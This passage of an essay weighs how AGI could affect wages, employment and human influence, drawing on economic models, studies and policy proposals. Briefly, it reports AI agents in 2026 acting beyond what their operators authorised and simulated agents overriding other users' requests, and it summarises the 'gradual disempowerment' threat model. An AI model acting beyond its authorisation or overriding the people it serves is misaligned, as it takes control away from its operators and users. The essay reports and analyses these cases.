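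| An hour of compute produces | Price of a report | Price of a lesson | Her better job | Her hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reports or 10 lessons | $0.75 | $1.50 | Teaching | $3.00 |
| 20 reports or 100 lessons | $0.75 | $0.15 | Writing | $0.75 |
| 200 reports or 100 lessons | $0.075 | $0.15 | Teaching | $0.30 |

She always has a job, and her pay always buys at least as many reports or lessons as she could have produced herself, which is a small example of Restrepo's guarantee. But if a room costs $20 a day, she can afford it by working eight hours at $3 an hour but not at 30 cents. The rent might fall if AI made building cheaper, or rise if the same land were in demand for data centres. Comparative advantage determines which job suits her best, but it doesn't ensure that she can live on the pay. Hiring, insuring and supervising her could also easily cost an employer more than 30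 cents an hour.

Her pay could fall more slowly than the table suggests, because compute might become more expensive as it becomes more productive. In Restrepo's model, no such price change protects workers' share of income. He compares people to a small country trading with a huge one that can produce both goods and so sets their prices.

### Four outcomes from Google DeepMind

In these models a worker competes with a machine task by task, but most people work in organisations. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, Google DeepMind, 31 October 2026) therefore separates competence (how well an agent or person does a task) from coordination (how well they work with others).

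The paper's example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence depends most on its weaker skill, so a coder alone scores only 1.8 overall, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. The paper calls this "mosaic intelligence", which means that a team of people can outperform an AI that is better than each of them alone.

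Coordination determines how big a firm should be. Larger firms can divide work more finely but lose more in meetings and handovers. If c is the average coordination score, the best size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

A firm with a score of 0.75 does best with 6 members, and one with 0.95 does best with 34. As the score approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a bigger firm always produces more per member.

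The next table gives the results when a copy of the AI costs 1 and people can get 0.25 without working.

| AI's abilities | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| "Minimal AGI": about average at both tasks and coordination | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
| "Supercompetent": better than anyone at tasks, no better at coordination | Earn 0.39 | Earn 0.48 |
| "Supercooperative": coordination above 1, modest at tasks | All keep working | Some lose their jobs |
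| Superintelligence: better than anyone at both | Keep working in a small market | Lose their jobs |

In the last two cases one giant AI firm takes over the large market, and people keep working only in the small one. Employment is also a poor guide to pay. In the "minimal AGI" case nobody loses a job, but coders and writers lose 30 percent of their income. In the supercompetent case people earn less than half the cost of a copy.

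They accept such pay because their alternative is worth only 0.25. When Imas and colleagues raise it to 1, the price of a copy, and AI has modest task skill, all twelve coders and writers work until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. Then all twelve stop, because AI firms become cheaper than human ones. A generous public income would also raise that alternative, so fewer people might work while everyone lived better.

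Imas and colleagues, whose employer sells AI, stress that these are not forecasts. They assume a single type of AI, so every copy has the same weaknesses. A company could instead combine a model trained for code with one trained for writing, which would give machines varied strengths, as people have. So the human advantage may not last as long as the example implies.

Today's agents coordinate poorly. According to estimates the paper cites, doubling a team of agents raises its output by only about 40 to 60 percent, though this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. If the model is right, tests of a single agent will miss gains in coordination, the improvement that matters most for jobs. Infobae adds that nobody knows how far off the threshold is.

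### Why buyers might still want a person

Some customers want a person to do the work even when a machine does it equally well. Suppose workers now receive 60 percent of all income, and that after full automation people spend 10 percent of it on live music, therapy and other services they want only from a person. Total wages would match today's once the economy was six times as large, and would keep rising as it grew. If owners put half of all income into more computers, people would spend 10 percent of only the other half on these services, and the economy would have to be twelve times as large. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, in a discussion with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, one speaker pointed out that machines don't care whether a human barista makes the coffee. Imas answered that individual economists' forecasts are of little use on such questions because they disagree so widely.

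The preference for human workers may also weaken. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. They expect some of these to come under pressure if AI judges prove fairer, or if people can no longer tell a robot priest from a human one. Demand for a concert or a friend's cooking is probably safer, because the person is part of what the audience or guest wants.

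People could also earn money by being legally responsible for AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it, so checking becomes the scarce activity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes most labour going to machines while people move to verification. But AI that could do every task could also check work, leaving people only the duty to answer for mistakes, which might occupy very few of them. One engineer could sign off designs from a thousand AI systems, and an insured company could compensate victims better than she could.

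Governments could still require people to do certain jobs, which would keep wages up by keeping labour scarce. Korinek and Suh test a limit of this kind in their 20-year scenario. It starts to hold back automation after year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but it eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

People could keep physical jobs the longest, because many movements that people find easy take enormous amounts of compute to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* relaxes Restrepo's assumptions and finds that people can keep doing such work for a long time, or indefinitely if compute stops growing. Workers' share of income then stays above zero.

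However, displaced office workers would compete for the physical jobs. Suppose 40 of 100 equally paid workers do physical work, and customers always spend 40 percent of their money on it. If AI takes over the other 60 jobs and all 100 workers share the physical work, pay falls unless total income rises to at least 2.5 times its original level. Better robots would then remove the protection that physical work gives, and AI that can do research might help build them.

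Owning capital is the only one of these protections that grows stronger as AI takes over more work. In the table of machines and workers, full automation produces 11 per person. Everyone would receive that amount if they owned equal shares of the machines, compared with 7.2 when machines could do 70 percent of tasks.

Suppose instead that one person in ten owns 90 percent of the machines and the other nine share the rest equally. Moving from 70 percent to full automation would raise the rich person's income from about 27 to 91 and cut each of the others' incomes from 4.9 to 2.1. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. People would need enough political influence to obtain either one after employers had stopped needing them.

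### Amplified but not needed

Restrepo's title refers to what people would lose besides pay. If half of all workers stopped today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world nobody would miss them. Pensioners already live a little like this, supported by savings or other people's taxes and free to choose what to do. Many enjoy it, though most can also look back on work that others needed.

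Someone in that position could still do far more than before. She could have a book translated, get a second opinion on a diagnosis or design a house for her family. This is a form of amplification, like the hotel owner's website, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to hire her. But Engelbart imagined a computer that would make his architect's own skill more useful, while this person's skill would matter less than what she wanted and how much compute she could afford.

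At $3 an hour, the teacher earns enough in a day to buy 32 reports, which would take her 32 hours to write. After paying $20 for her room, she has $4 left, enough for 16 minutes of compute, or about five reports. An extra hour of compute a day, from a share in a data centre or a public allowance, would give her another 20 reports, more than twice as many as she could write in a working day.

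## How competition favours replacing people, and what people could lose

A teacher's pay could fall to 30 cents an hour without any developer wanting it to. Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman all say they want AI that extends what people can do, and they may well mean it. But customers, investors, tax laws and rivals also influence what their companies build, and most of that influence favours AI that replaces people.

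### What employers will pay for

When the American start-up Mechanize launched in 2025 with the aim of automating all work, it pointed to the size of the market. Workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, while companies and governments spend a little over $1 trillion a year on software.

The same difference appears in a single employer's costs. Suppose a support agent costs $40,000 a year and an AI assistant raises her output by 14 percent, the gain reported in the first version of Brynjolfsson's study. The employer can then get the same work from 12 percent fewer agents, so the assistant is worth at most about $4,900 a year for each agent. A system that did the whole job would be worth up to $40,000, about eight times as much. Competition between suppliers would lower both prices, but investors would still see more money to be made from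 replacing the agent.

An assistant could be worth more than $40,000 if it let the agent do something new, such as redesigning the product that customers keep complaining about. But the employer would have to reorganise the firm and find buyers before it earned any of that money, whereas it already has a wage bill it could cut. Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap* that labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. A manager can automate one task, compare the results and leave the rest of the business unchanged. Many investors also prefer companies that can grow without hiring.

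### When a reviewer is worth the money

A person who approves every step slows an agent down and costs money. Suppose an insurer's agent costs $1 per claim and settles 3 in every 100 claims wrongly. A reviewer who checks every claim adds $5 per claim and catches two-thirds of the mistakes.

| Cost of a mistake to the insurer | Cost per claim without a reviewer | Cost per claim with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
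| $100 | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| $250 | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| $1,000 | $31.00 | $16.00 |

The reviewer saves the insurer money only if a mistake costs it more than $250. If the agent improves until it gets 3 in 1,000 wrong, that figure rises to $2,500. This counts only the insurer's own losses. If it wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim and the customer gives up, the customer bears the loss, and the insurer has no financial reason to pay for the check. A rival that drops its reviewers can charge less and take customers from insurers that keep theirs.

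Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this pressure throughout the economy and between states. They think companies that keep strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and that countries relying on people for defence may fall behind those that hand more power to AI. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security when they hire people, while few comparable rules apply to AI. The pressure also grows when students and employers believe AI will soon do a job, because they stop investing in the skills the job needs and AI then becomes harder to do without.

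### Taxes, and tests against people

The United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the first also owes payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax. The example exaggerates the pressure on employers, because their employees' income tax costs them money only if they have to raise wages to make up for it.

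Acemoglu estimates that companies get a tax advantage of 20 to 25 percent from automating when a machine and a worker could do the same job at a similar cost, according to *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, Yeni Akit's report on his 2026 article in *Nature*. On that estimate, a company would save money by using a machine that cost a fifth more than the worker before tax, even though the economy would use more resources to do the same job.

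AI researchers also often measure progress against people. Brynjolfsson says professors like to set their students the problem of matching human performance because a task that people already do is certainly possible and probably useful. Researchers can also learn much sooner whether a model can beat people than whether it can help them. A laboratory can run a benchmark overnight, whereas METR had to run a trial with working programmers to find out whether AI sped them up. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan blame the bias towards automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science, which they think has no clear programme for designing AI that works with people.

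### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson named his "Turing Trap" after that test. He expects human-like AI to create enormous wealth, but he fears that people whose work it replaces will lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. They would be trapped because, without that power, they couldn't improve their position.

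His argument begins with what workers know. Nobody knows enough to run even a medium-sized business alone, so a company has to share its income and decisions with many people who each know a part. An employer can't own or sell what an employee knows until it has recorded that knowledge in software. The support agents whose best conversations trained the firm's assistant have less bargaining power when they ask for a raise.

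A government could tax the owners of the machines and give everyone a share. Brynjolfsson accepts that this is possible in principle, but thinks the recipients could do little if the people in control changed their minds. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not provide the compensation.

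Brynjolfsson also argues that copying people creates less value than extending what they can do. If the mythical Greek inventor Daedalus had built machines that did every job of his day, from herding sheep to making pots, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pots, but no modern medicine. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, while Amazon changed how people find and buy books. He adds that typical wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, largely because technology made workers more capable instead of replacing them.

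This second argument applies better to the AI of 2022 than to AGI. Daedalus's machines could do only what the Greeks already did, but AGI could also invent medicines and run factories, so a society that automated everything could still get new products. The argument about bargaining power is stronger for AGI, because workers would know almost nothing that a company could not get elsewhere.

### Why the market may not correct itself

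Acemoglu and colleagues think several market failures discourage companies from adopting tools that help workers, even when those tools would create more value. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it, even if another tool would raise output more. Managers may also want to replace workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, a premium economists call a rent.

Suppose the staff behind a hit product earn $600,000 in total but could earn only $400,000 elsewhere. Machines could do the same work for $500,000. If the firm buys the machines, its owners gain $100,000, its workers lose $200,000, and the economy as a whole is $100,000 poorer. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

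Developers have their own reasons to build for automation. The leading AI companies already know how to sell it to businesses, and start-ups that build on their platforms tend to follow them. A tool that teaches workers new skills may take years to develop, and some workers may not want to learn it. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years will also see little point in building tools to help people work. Acemoglu argues, in an essay summarised by ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), that expectations of automation can be self-fulfilling. Businesses plan for automation because they expect tech companies to offer nothing else, and tech companies then build it because they see no demand for alternatives.

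The same essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), gives a good example of a neglected tool. Acemoglu has dictated his work since 1997, when he injured both arms. His program was already about 95 percent accurate, and speech recognition kept improving for decades. But the program's maker changed hands several times, and one later owner focused on hospitals and corporate customers, so the personal computer version barely improved.

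The three economists acknowledge that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI investment goes into automation, and that their own evidence is anecdotal. They also show how hard it is to classify a tool as pro-worker. Empowerment Companion, an assistant for low-paid cleaners, explains tasks and checks finished work. Amazon Flex, which they would not call pro-worker, manages and dismisses delivery drivers through an app. They suspect that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer intends, which can change after the tool is bought.

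### The case against steering

Gans, the Toronto economist who co-wrote "O-Ring Automation", finds the idea of pro-worker AI confused. He argues that a tool can't easily expand what workers can do and also raise the value of their expertise, because spreading expertise makes it less scarce. Schools spread expertise too. Literate people once earned a large premium, which shrank when everyone learned to read, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

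Gans wants economists to start by identifying a cost that the market leaves out, as they did with pollution. He doesn't think his opponents have clearly shown one. The tax advantage and the incentive to replace well-paid workers seem to me fairly specific candidates, though a government couldn't tell from either which tools to support. The economics writer Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*, much as Tadepalli does, that no economist can predict which technologies will help workers.

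*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on social media in October 2026, along with Gans's replies. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He thinks AI companies wrongly treat goal-driven, autonomous behaviour as intelligence, although plants and insects behave that way too. Gans replied that Acemoglu had put the question more sharply in an earlier article, where he asked whose objectives AI should serve. That question matters for jobs because an agent that did exactly what its owner wanted could still put everyone else out of work.

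### The case for automating everything

In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Mechanize's founders go much further than Gans, arguing that people discover the course of technology more than they choose it. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, and the peoples of the Americas developed farming and cities without contact with Europe. Societies also rarely give up a technology that would make them much richer or stronger. AI may work alongside people at first, but the founders expect systems that replace people to be so much more competitive that someone will build them.

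They also think full automation would be good. It could produce far more of everything, including medical treatment, and people could live on investments and public payments instead of wages.

Mechanize sells training material for AI agents, so it would profit if others shared this view. The history it cites supports the narrower conclusion that somebody will find out how to automate most work, but it doesn't show how soon or who will own the result. France and Germany both know how to build nuclear reactors, but France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Mechanize could fairly answer that full automation might give a country an overwhelming advantage, which nuclear power never did. In that case, whether automation is good depends on whether its owners would have a reason to keep supporting people whose work they no longer need.

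### Companies that brought people back

Replacing people sometimes puts companies at a competitive disadvantage. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, because it had misjudged how many calls its staff still had to handle. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses have changed their plans after similar disappointments.

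Acemoglu expected this, saying that replacing employees with AI agents is often "a losing proposition", as reported in Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). Software can process an X-ray technician's images, for example, but it doesn't take patients' histories, organise records or talk to other staff. In 2024 he predicted that AI would take over no more than 5 percent of work within ten years. He reasoned that it could automate about 20 percent, and that companies would actually automate about a quarter of that. He now says the models have improved much faster than he and many others expected.

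If replacing people loses money, competition should push companies towards tools that help workers, and there would be less need to steer them that way. Acemoglu can answer that companies can't buy tools nobody sells. The reversals support his view of what AI could do in 2024 and 2025, but they don't show what companies will do when a voice bot handles every call well. The reversals also corrected only the mistakes that hurt the companies, so a customer who gave up on the bot without complaining would not have brought anyone's job back.

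### Why governments and companies need people

If developers do reach AGI, Acemoglu expects people to lose much more than pay. "Goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs," he said in April 2026, according to The Logic. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account, in six steps, of how these losses could happen without any AI seizing power.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
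2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because companies and governments can't function without their work.
3. If AI supplies the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already harm people, and AI could pursue them more effectively. It could make content more addictive, for example.
5. Losing influence in one place makes it harder to keep elsewhere. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that protect them.
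6. People could end up unable to affect what happens to them, perhaps even to secure food and land.

The economy's dependence on wages is easy to miss because it has always been there. Most American income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of the economy. Coffee reaches the shops because the people who grow, ship and serve it want pay, and their customers have pay to spend. If AI did the work, producing goods would no longer provide people with wages to buy them.

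States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by income tax has reason to educate its citizens, and one that needs soldiers can't mistreat too many of their families. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. AI could remove these limits by generating most of the tax revenue, watching for unrest and operating weapons. Governments might also lose control of these systems, since in 2026 agents from several AI companies acted beyond what their operators had authorised.

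Acemoglu and colleagues describe a small version of this at Teleperformance, a call centre company that has used cameras in the homes of its workers in Colombia to detect whether they are eating or looking at a phone. If managers can enforce compliance this way, they have less reason to earn it through good pay or goodwill.

AI may also change culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that destroyed their communities usually died out. AI could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People published their conversations with it, which became training material, and a few lines of prompting can now make later models from other companies produce the same character. The harm was small, but the character spread without anyone having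 to intend it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, but people may keep their influence for longer than that step suggests. In the earlier table of machines and workers, people still received most of the income when machines could do 70 percent of tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore depends on AI taking over nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed some people, those people would keep their bargaining power, though everyone else might not.

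### States that live off oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a world with AGI to countries that live off oil. A government that can fund itself by selling oil needs its people's taxes less, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. AGI could put every powerful company and government in that position. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison. In Qatar, for instance, citizens pay no personal income tax and receive generous public services, but can't vote their ruler out.

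Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, covering many decades, found that oil had not, on the whole, made countries less democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. So oil wealth seems most dangerous where institutions were already weak, which is mildly reassuring for democracies that reach AGI with their institutions intact.

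AGI could still do more damage than oil, because an oil state needs people to work as soldiers, police and clerks, and a state with capable AI might not. An oil state also earns money from oil in its own territory, while the profits from AI may go abroad, as they would if the Nairobi call centre lost its clients to a Californian company.

### Welfare, votes and shares

Rich countries already support many people who don't work, including children, pensioners and people too ill to have a job. Public social spending averages about a fifth of national income among OECD members. This shows that people can have decent lives without earning wages. But nobody has tried a welfare state in which hardly anyone works. Workers pay much of the tax that funds today's support, and most of them expect to need it one day or have relatives who do.

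People without jobs can still vote. Pensioners do, and politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting their pensions. If nearly everyone lived on public payments, nearly every voter would want to protect those payments, so democracy might defend people better than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They answer that elections could continue but matter less, with AI drafting laws too complex for voters or politicians to follow. They also warn that redistribution would shift the problem to the state, which would have economic power over its citizens instead of depending on them, because it could threaten to stop their payments.

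Shares give people an income that no employer or minister has to approve each year. But people could become much richer as owners and still lose influence. Suppose people own 90 percent of all capital, and AI-run companies with no human owners hold the other 10 percent. All capital earns 10 percent a year. People spend half their return and reinvest the rest, while the AI companies reinvest everything.

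| After | People's capital, as a multiple of today's | People's share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 4.3 | 69% |
| 60 years | 18.7 | 36% |

Companies could exist without human owners only if the law allowed it, and lawmakers could forbid it. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people would have more than ever but decide less of what the economy produced. People would still need courts and police to protect what they owned.

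## Proposals for building AI that extends human work

Many economists and computer scientists think people can still steer AI away from replacing them. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI experts, including 17 Nobel laureates, called for incentives and institutions to steer it that way, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Such proposals aim to change how engineers design AI, what companies gain from different uses of it, or who receives the income it produces.

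### Agents that show their work

In their October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan outline research that could make AI a better partner, starting with showing users more of its work. Developers usually judge a system by its final output alone. A lawyer who doubts a brief the system wrote can only reject it or start again. Unger and Narayanan want "white-box" agents that also show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties. The lawyer could then notice that the agent had relied on an overturned judgment and correct that one step.

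To work the way people do, a model needs examples of people working, which Unger and Narayanan call process traces. Printing out the model's steps would not be enough, because it may reach its answer by a route that no lawyer would recognise. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings can produce a picture in the same style, but it can't take a student through the making of one because its training data includes none of the painters' revisions. Programmers are unusual in having left a public record of their changes, in online code repositories, and lawyers and doctors have nothing comparable.

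Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose open-source software had never existed, so companies had trained coding agents to output only binaries, long strings of machine instructions that people can barely read. A programmer could run the finished program and ask for another if it failed, but she couldn't easily correct a line, reuse a part or learn how the agent had solved the problem. Unger and Narayanan think programmers would find this dystopian, because the agent would replace them instead of amplifying what they can do. They want to give other professions what code repositories and coding agents gave programmers.

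The thought experiment is more convincing about control than about jobs. Programmers can read everything today's coding agents write, but Amodei still expects Anthropic to need fewer junior staff. Seeing an AI's steps also helps only when checking a step is quicker than redoing it, as it was for radiologists in the Swedish screening trial.

Process traces could also teach agents to work alone. Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" to collect them, both by specialist companies such as Mercor and by Meta, which studies its own employees. They admit that much of this collection serves automation. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) treats augmentation as only the first stage of adoption, where companies start because they don't have to reorganise. At this stage, a teacher might use AI to help draft a lesson plan. In the next stage, the teacher largely hands the task over.

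### Agents fast enough for a conversation

Unger and Narayanan also want faster agents. They point out that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, talking to him would turn into delegating to him. A user whose agent takes that long can correct it at most 24 times in an eight-hour day, so she has good reason to hand over larger jobs and look only at the results.

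According to *Human Agent Framework* (2025), a Microsoft paper, users of most current systems must either set a rigid workflow beforehand or watch the system run on its own. Professionals seldom follow a fixed plan, because their goals change as they learn more. *AI as Collaborative Partner* (Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) describes much research on human-AI teams as similarly rigid, with people giving orders and both sides taking turns speaking in complete sentences. A faster agent would give people more chances to improve the work, but also to make it worse by overruling the AI when it was right.

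An agent's predictability matters as well as its speed. In his keynote, Narayanan complained that the industry builds agents for collaboration the same way it builds agents for automation. An agent that processes invoices on its own should do the same thing every time, but one that helps a novelist should explore and sometimes surprise her.

Narayanan's team also studied why companies struggle to automate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can automate those and leave the rest to people. But if it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, the company can't safely automate any of them. Benchmarks give both agents the same score. In models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

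Narayanan concludes that, for now, a general-purpose agent in high-stakes work needs a person to control it. He compares that person to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. But cranes also replaced labourers who used to carry the load, and agents may need operators less as they become more reliable.

### Agents in a team

Most AI tools serve one user at a time, but most people work in groups. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), Ethan Mollick writes that giving 10,000 people a powerful AI just leaves a company with 10,000 private accounts. Executives tell him that a few teams of two or three people now finish projects that used to take dozens of people, and that this causes infighting and confusion about who should do what.

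In *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’*, Qadri and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that worked with several teams at a large technology company. The agent disrupted unwritten rules about how colleagues work together, and people had to renegotiate whom to trust and who was in charge.

Giving everyone a separate agent may not solve this. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups whose members shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the computing budget, and more food orders succeeded when agents had to read their messages before ordering. The users were simulated, and better designs may remove the problem. Still,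 the result suggests that Zuckerberg's promise of a personal superintelligence for everyone could help each user without helping the group.

### A search tool for patent examiners

Some collaborative tools are already in use. American patent examiners have to find out whether anyone has described an invention before. They used to search by exact terms, such as an author's name or a year, and could spend a day sifting through thousands of documents. Since 2021 the US Patent and Trademark Office has been adding AI to its search software, including a tool called More Like This. When an examiner marks a document as relevant, the tool finds others with related ideas, even if they use different words. Examiners can also give more weight to the new part of an invention and less to common industry terms. The tool returns results in seconds, while the old search took hours, according to Acemoglu and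 colleagues.

The tool gives the examiner a list of documents, so she has more to work with, but she still has to decide what they mean for the application. By June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. This shows that the tools are popular, but not that examiners now grant better patents.

The evidence is better for a much simpler tool used in China. Food couriers there often have to phone customers to get into a building, and couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that turned these couriers' text into speech and customers' speech into text. The couriers' reviews caught up, and they went on to outperform other couriers, which the economists attribute to their greater experience. By automating a task these couriers could not do well, the chatbot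 raised the value of their other skills.

### Nine policies

AI designs that extend human work may stay rare if companies earn more by replacing people. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson therefore propose nine policies for the United States.

| Policy | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to encourage tools that support staff |
| Expertise in government | Employ AI specialists who can advise every agency |
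| Research grants | Fund research on AI that collaborates with workers |
| Prizes | Let rival teams compete instead of buying to a fixed specification |
| Taxes | Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software |
| Competition | Scrutinise mergers and predatory pricing by dominant AI companies |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how employers develop and use AI |
| Rights over expertise | Give people more control over work that trains AI |
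| Licensing | Let less qualified workers do more when AI supports them |

One proposal is to tax labour and machines at more equal rates. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated effective American tax rates of at least 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on software and equipment. Suppose a worker costs a company $50,000 a year before these taxes, and a machine that does the same work costs $55,000. If the taxes are simply added to these costs, the worker costs $62,500 and the machine $57,750, so the company buys the machine. If both rates were 15 percent, the worker would cost $57,500 and the machine $63,250, so the company would keep the worker.

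Equal taxes therefore prevent only automation that is barely profitable. If AI cut the cost of the machine to $10,000, the government would have to tax it at 475 percent to make it as expensive as the worker.

In July 2025 Congress mostly moved in the opposite direction. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. Companies could already deduct wages, but they still owe payroll tax on them. The law also gave some workers temporary deductions for tips and overtime, which lower the tax on a small part of labour income.

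Public purchasing has a stronger record of changing what organisations use. Government insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money pays for 92 percent of school spending. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. Acemoglu and his co-authors want governments to set goals for AI in the same way. For example, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI.

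The precedent is also a warning, because the government spread electronic records very quickly without making them good for the people who had to use them. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that American doctors spent nearly two hours on electronic records and desk work for every hour with patients.

### Workers' say and workers' knowledge

One proposal is to give employees a say in a tool before their employer installs it. Acemoglu and colleagues want unions to represent workers' needs, and they want safety rules that limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring. Hollywood's screenwriters won a similar say over AI with their 2023 strike. Under their contract, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees.

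Few workers have that much leverage. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Unions also bargain mainly for people who already have jobs, but the payroll evidence suggests that young people whom firms never hired have lost the most so far. A union could protect its members from AI by agreeing to let employers hire fewer new workers.

Acemoglu and his co-authors want laws that give workers more ownership of what they know and create, though they don't specify exactly what workers would own. "Few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them," they write. Such laws would give rights over their expertise to the support agents whose best conversations trained their company's assistant.

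Authors have had some success in court, but on narrow grounds. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement paid authors for the piracy, not for the use of their books in training.

Even a clear right might be worth little to one worker. If a company has 5,000 support workers and needs conversations from only 500, it can leave out any worker who asks for a high price. Workers would have to bargain together to earn much. Such rights would also make process traces more expensive, which would hinder white-box agents as well as agents that replace people.

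The licensing proposal would let nurse practitioners take on some of doctors' work, or paralegals some of lawyers', with AI's help. Patients and clients should gain from lower prices, but doctors and lawyers would face more competition. Illinois used licences for the opposite purpose in August 2025, when it banned AI from providing therapy while letting licensed therapists use it for administrative and supporting work. This preserves therapists' jobs even if AI becomes better at therapy, but people who can't find or afford a therapist may go without.

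### Can anyone certify a tool in advance?

Tadepalli sorts these policies into two groups. Purchasing, research grants and prizes are in the group meant to change AI itself. He thinks this group can't work because nobody can certify a tool as good for workers without knowing how the economy will respond. For example, a prize committee looking at More Like This couldn't tell whether it was rewarding more thorough examinations or a smaller staff.

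He finds the other group of proposals coherent, including the policies on taxes, competition, worker voice, expertise and licensing. But he considers them redistribution, and thinks it misleads people to describe them as a better kind of AI.

He is right about certification, but a government doesn't have to reward a tool before seeing its effects. It could pay for a trial in a few hundred schools, measure how much pupils learn and how many teachers the schools employ, and renew the contract only if both results are good. A government is also often the employer. If the patent office adopts a search tool, Congress and the office decide how many examiners to keep, so they control part of the response, which a software buyer elsewhere can only guess at.

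"Redistribution" also describes some of the policies poorly. In the tax example, unequal taxes make a company spend $55,000 of the economy's resources on work that a person would do for $50,000. Equalizing the taxes raises total output as well as the worker's income. Tadepalli's label suits rights over expertise better, since they mainly move money from AI companies to the people whose work trained the models.

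### Access and ownership

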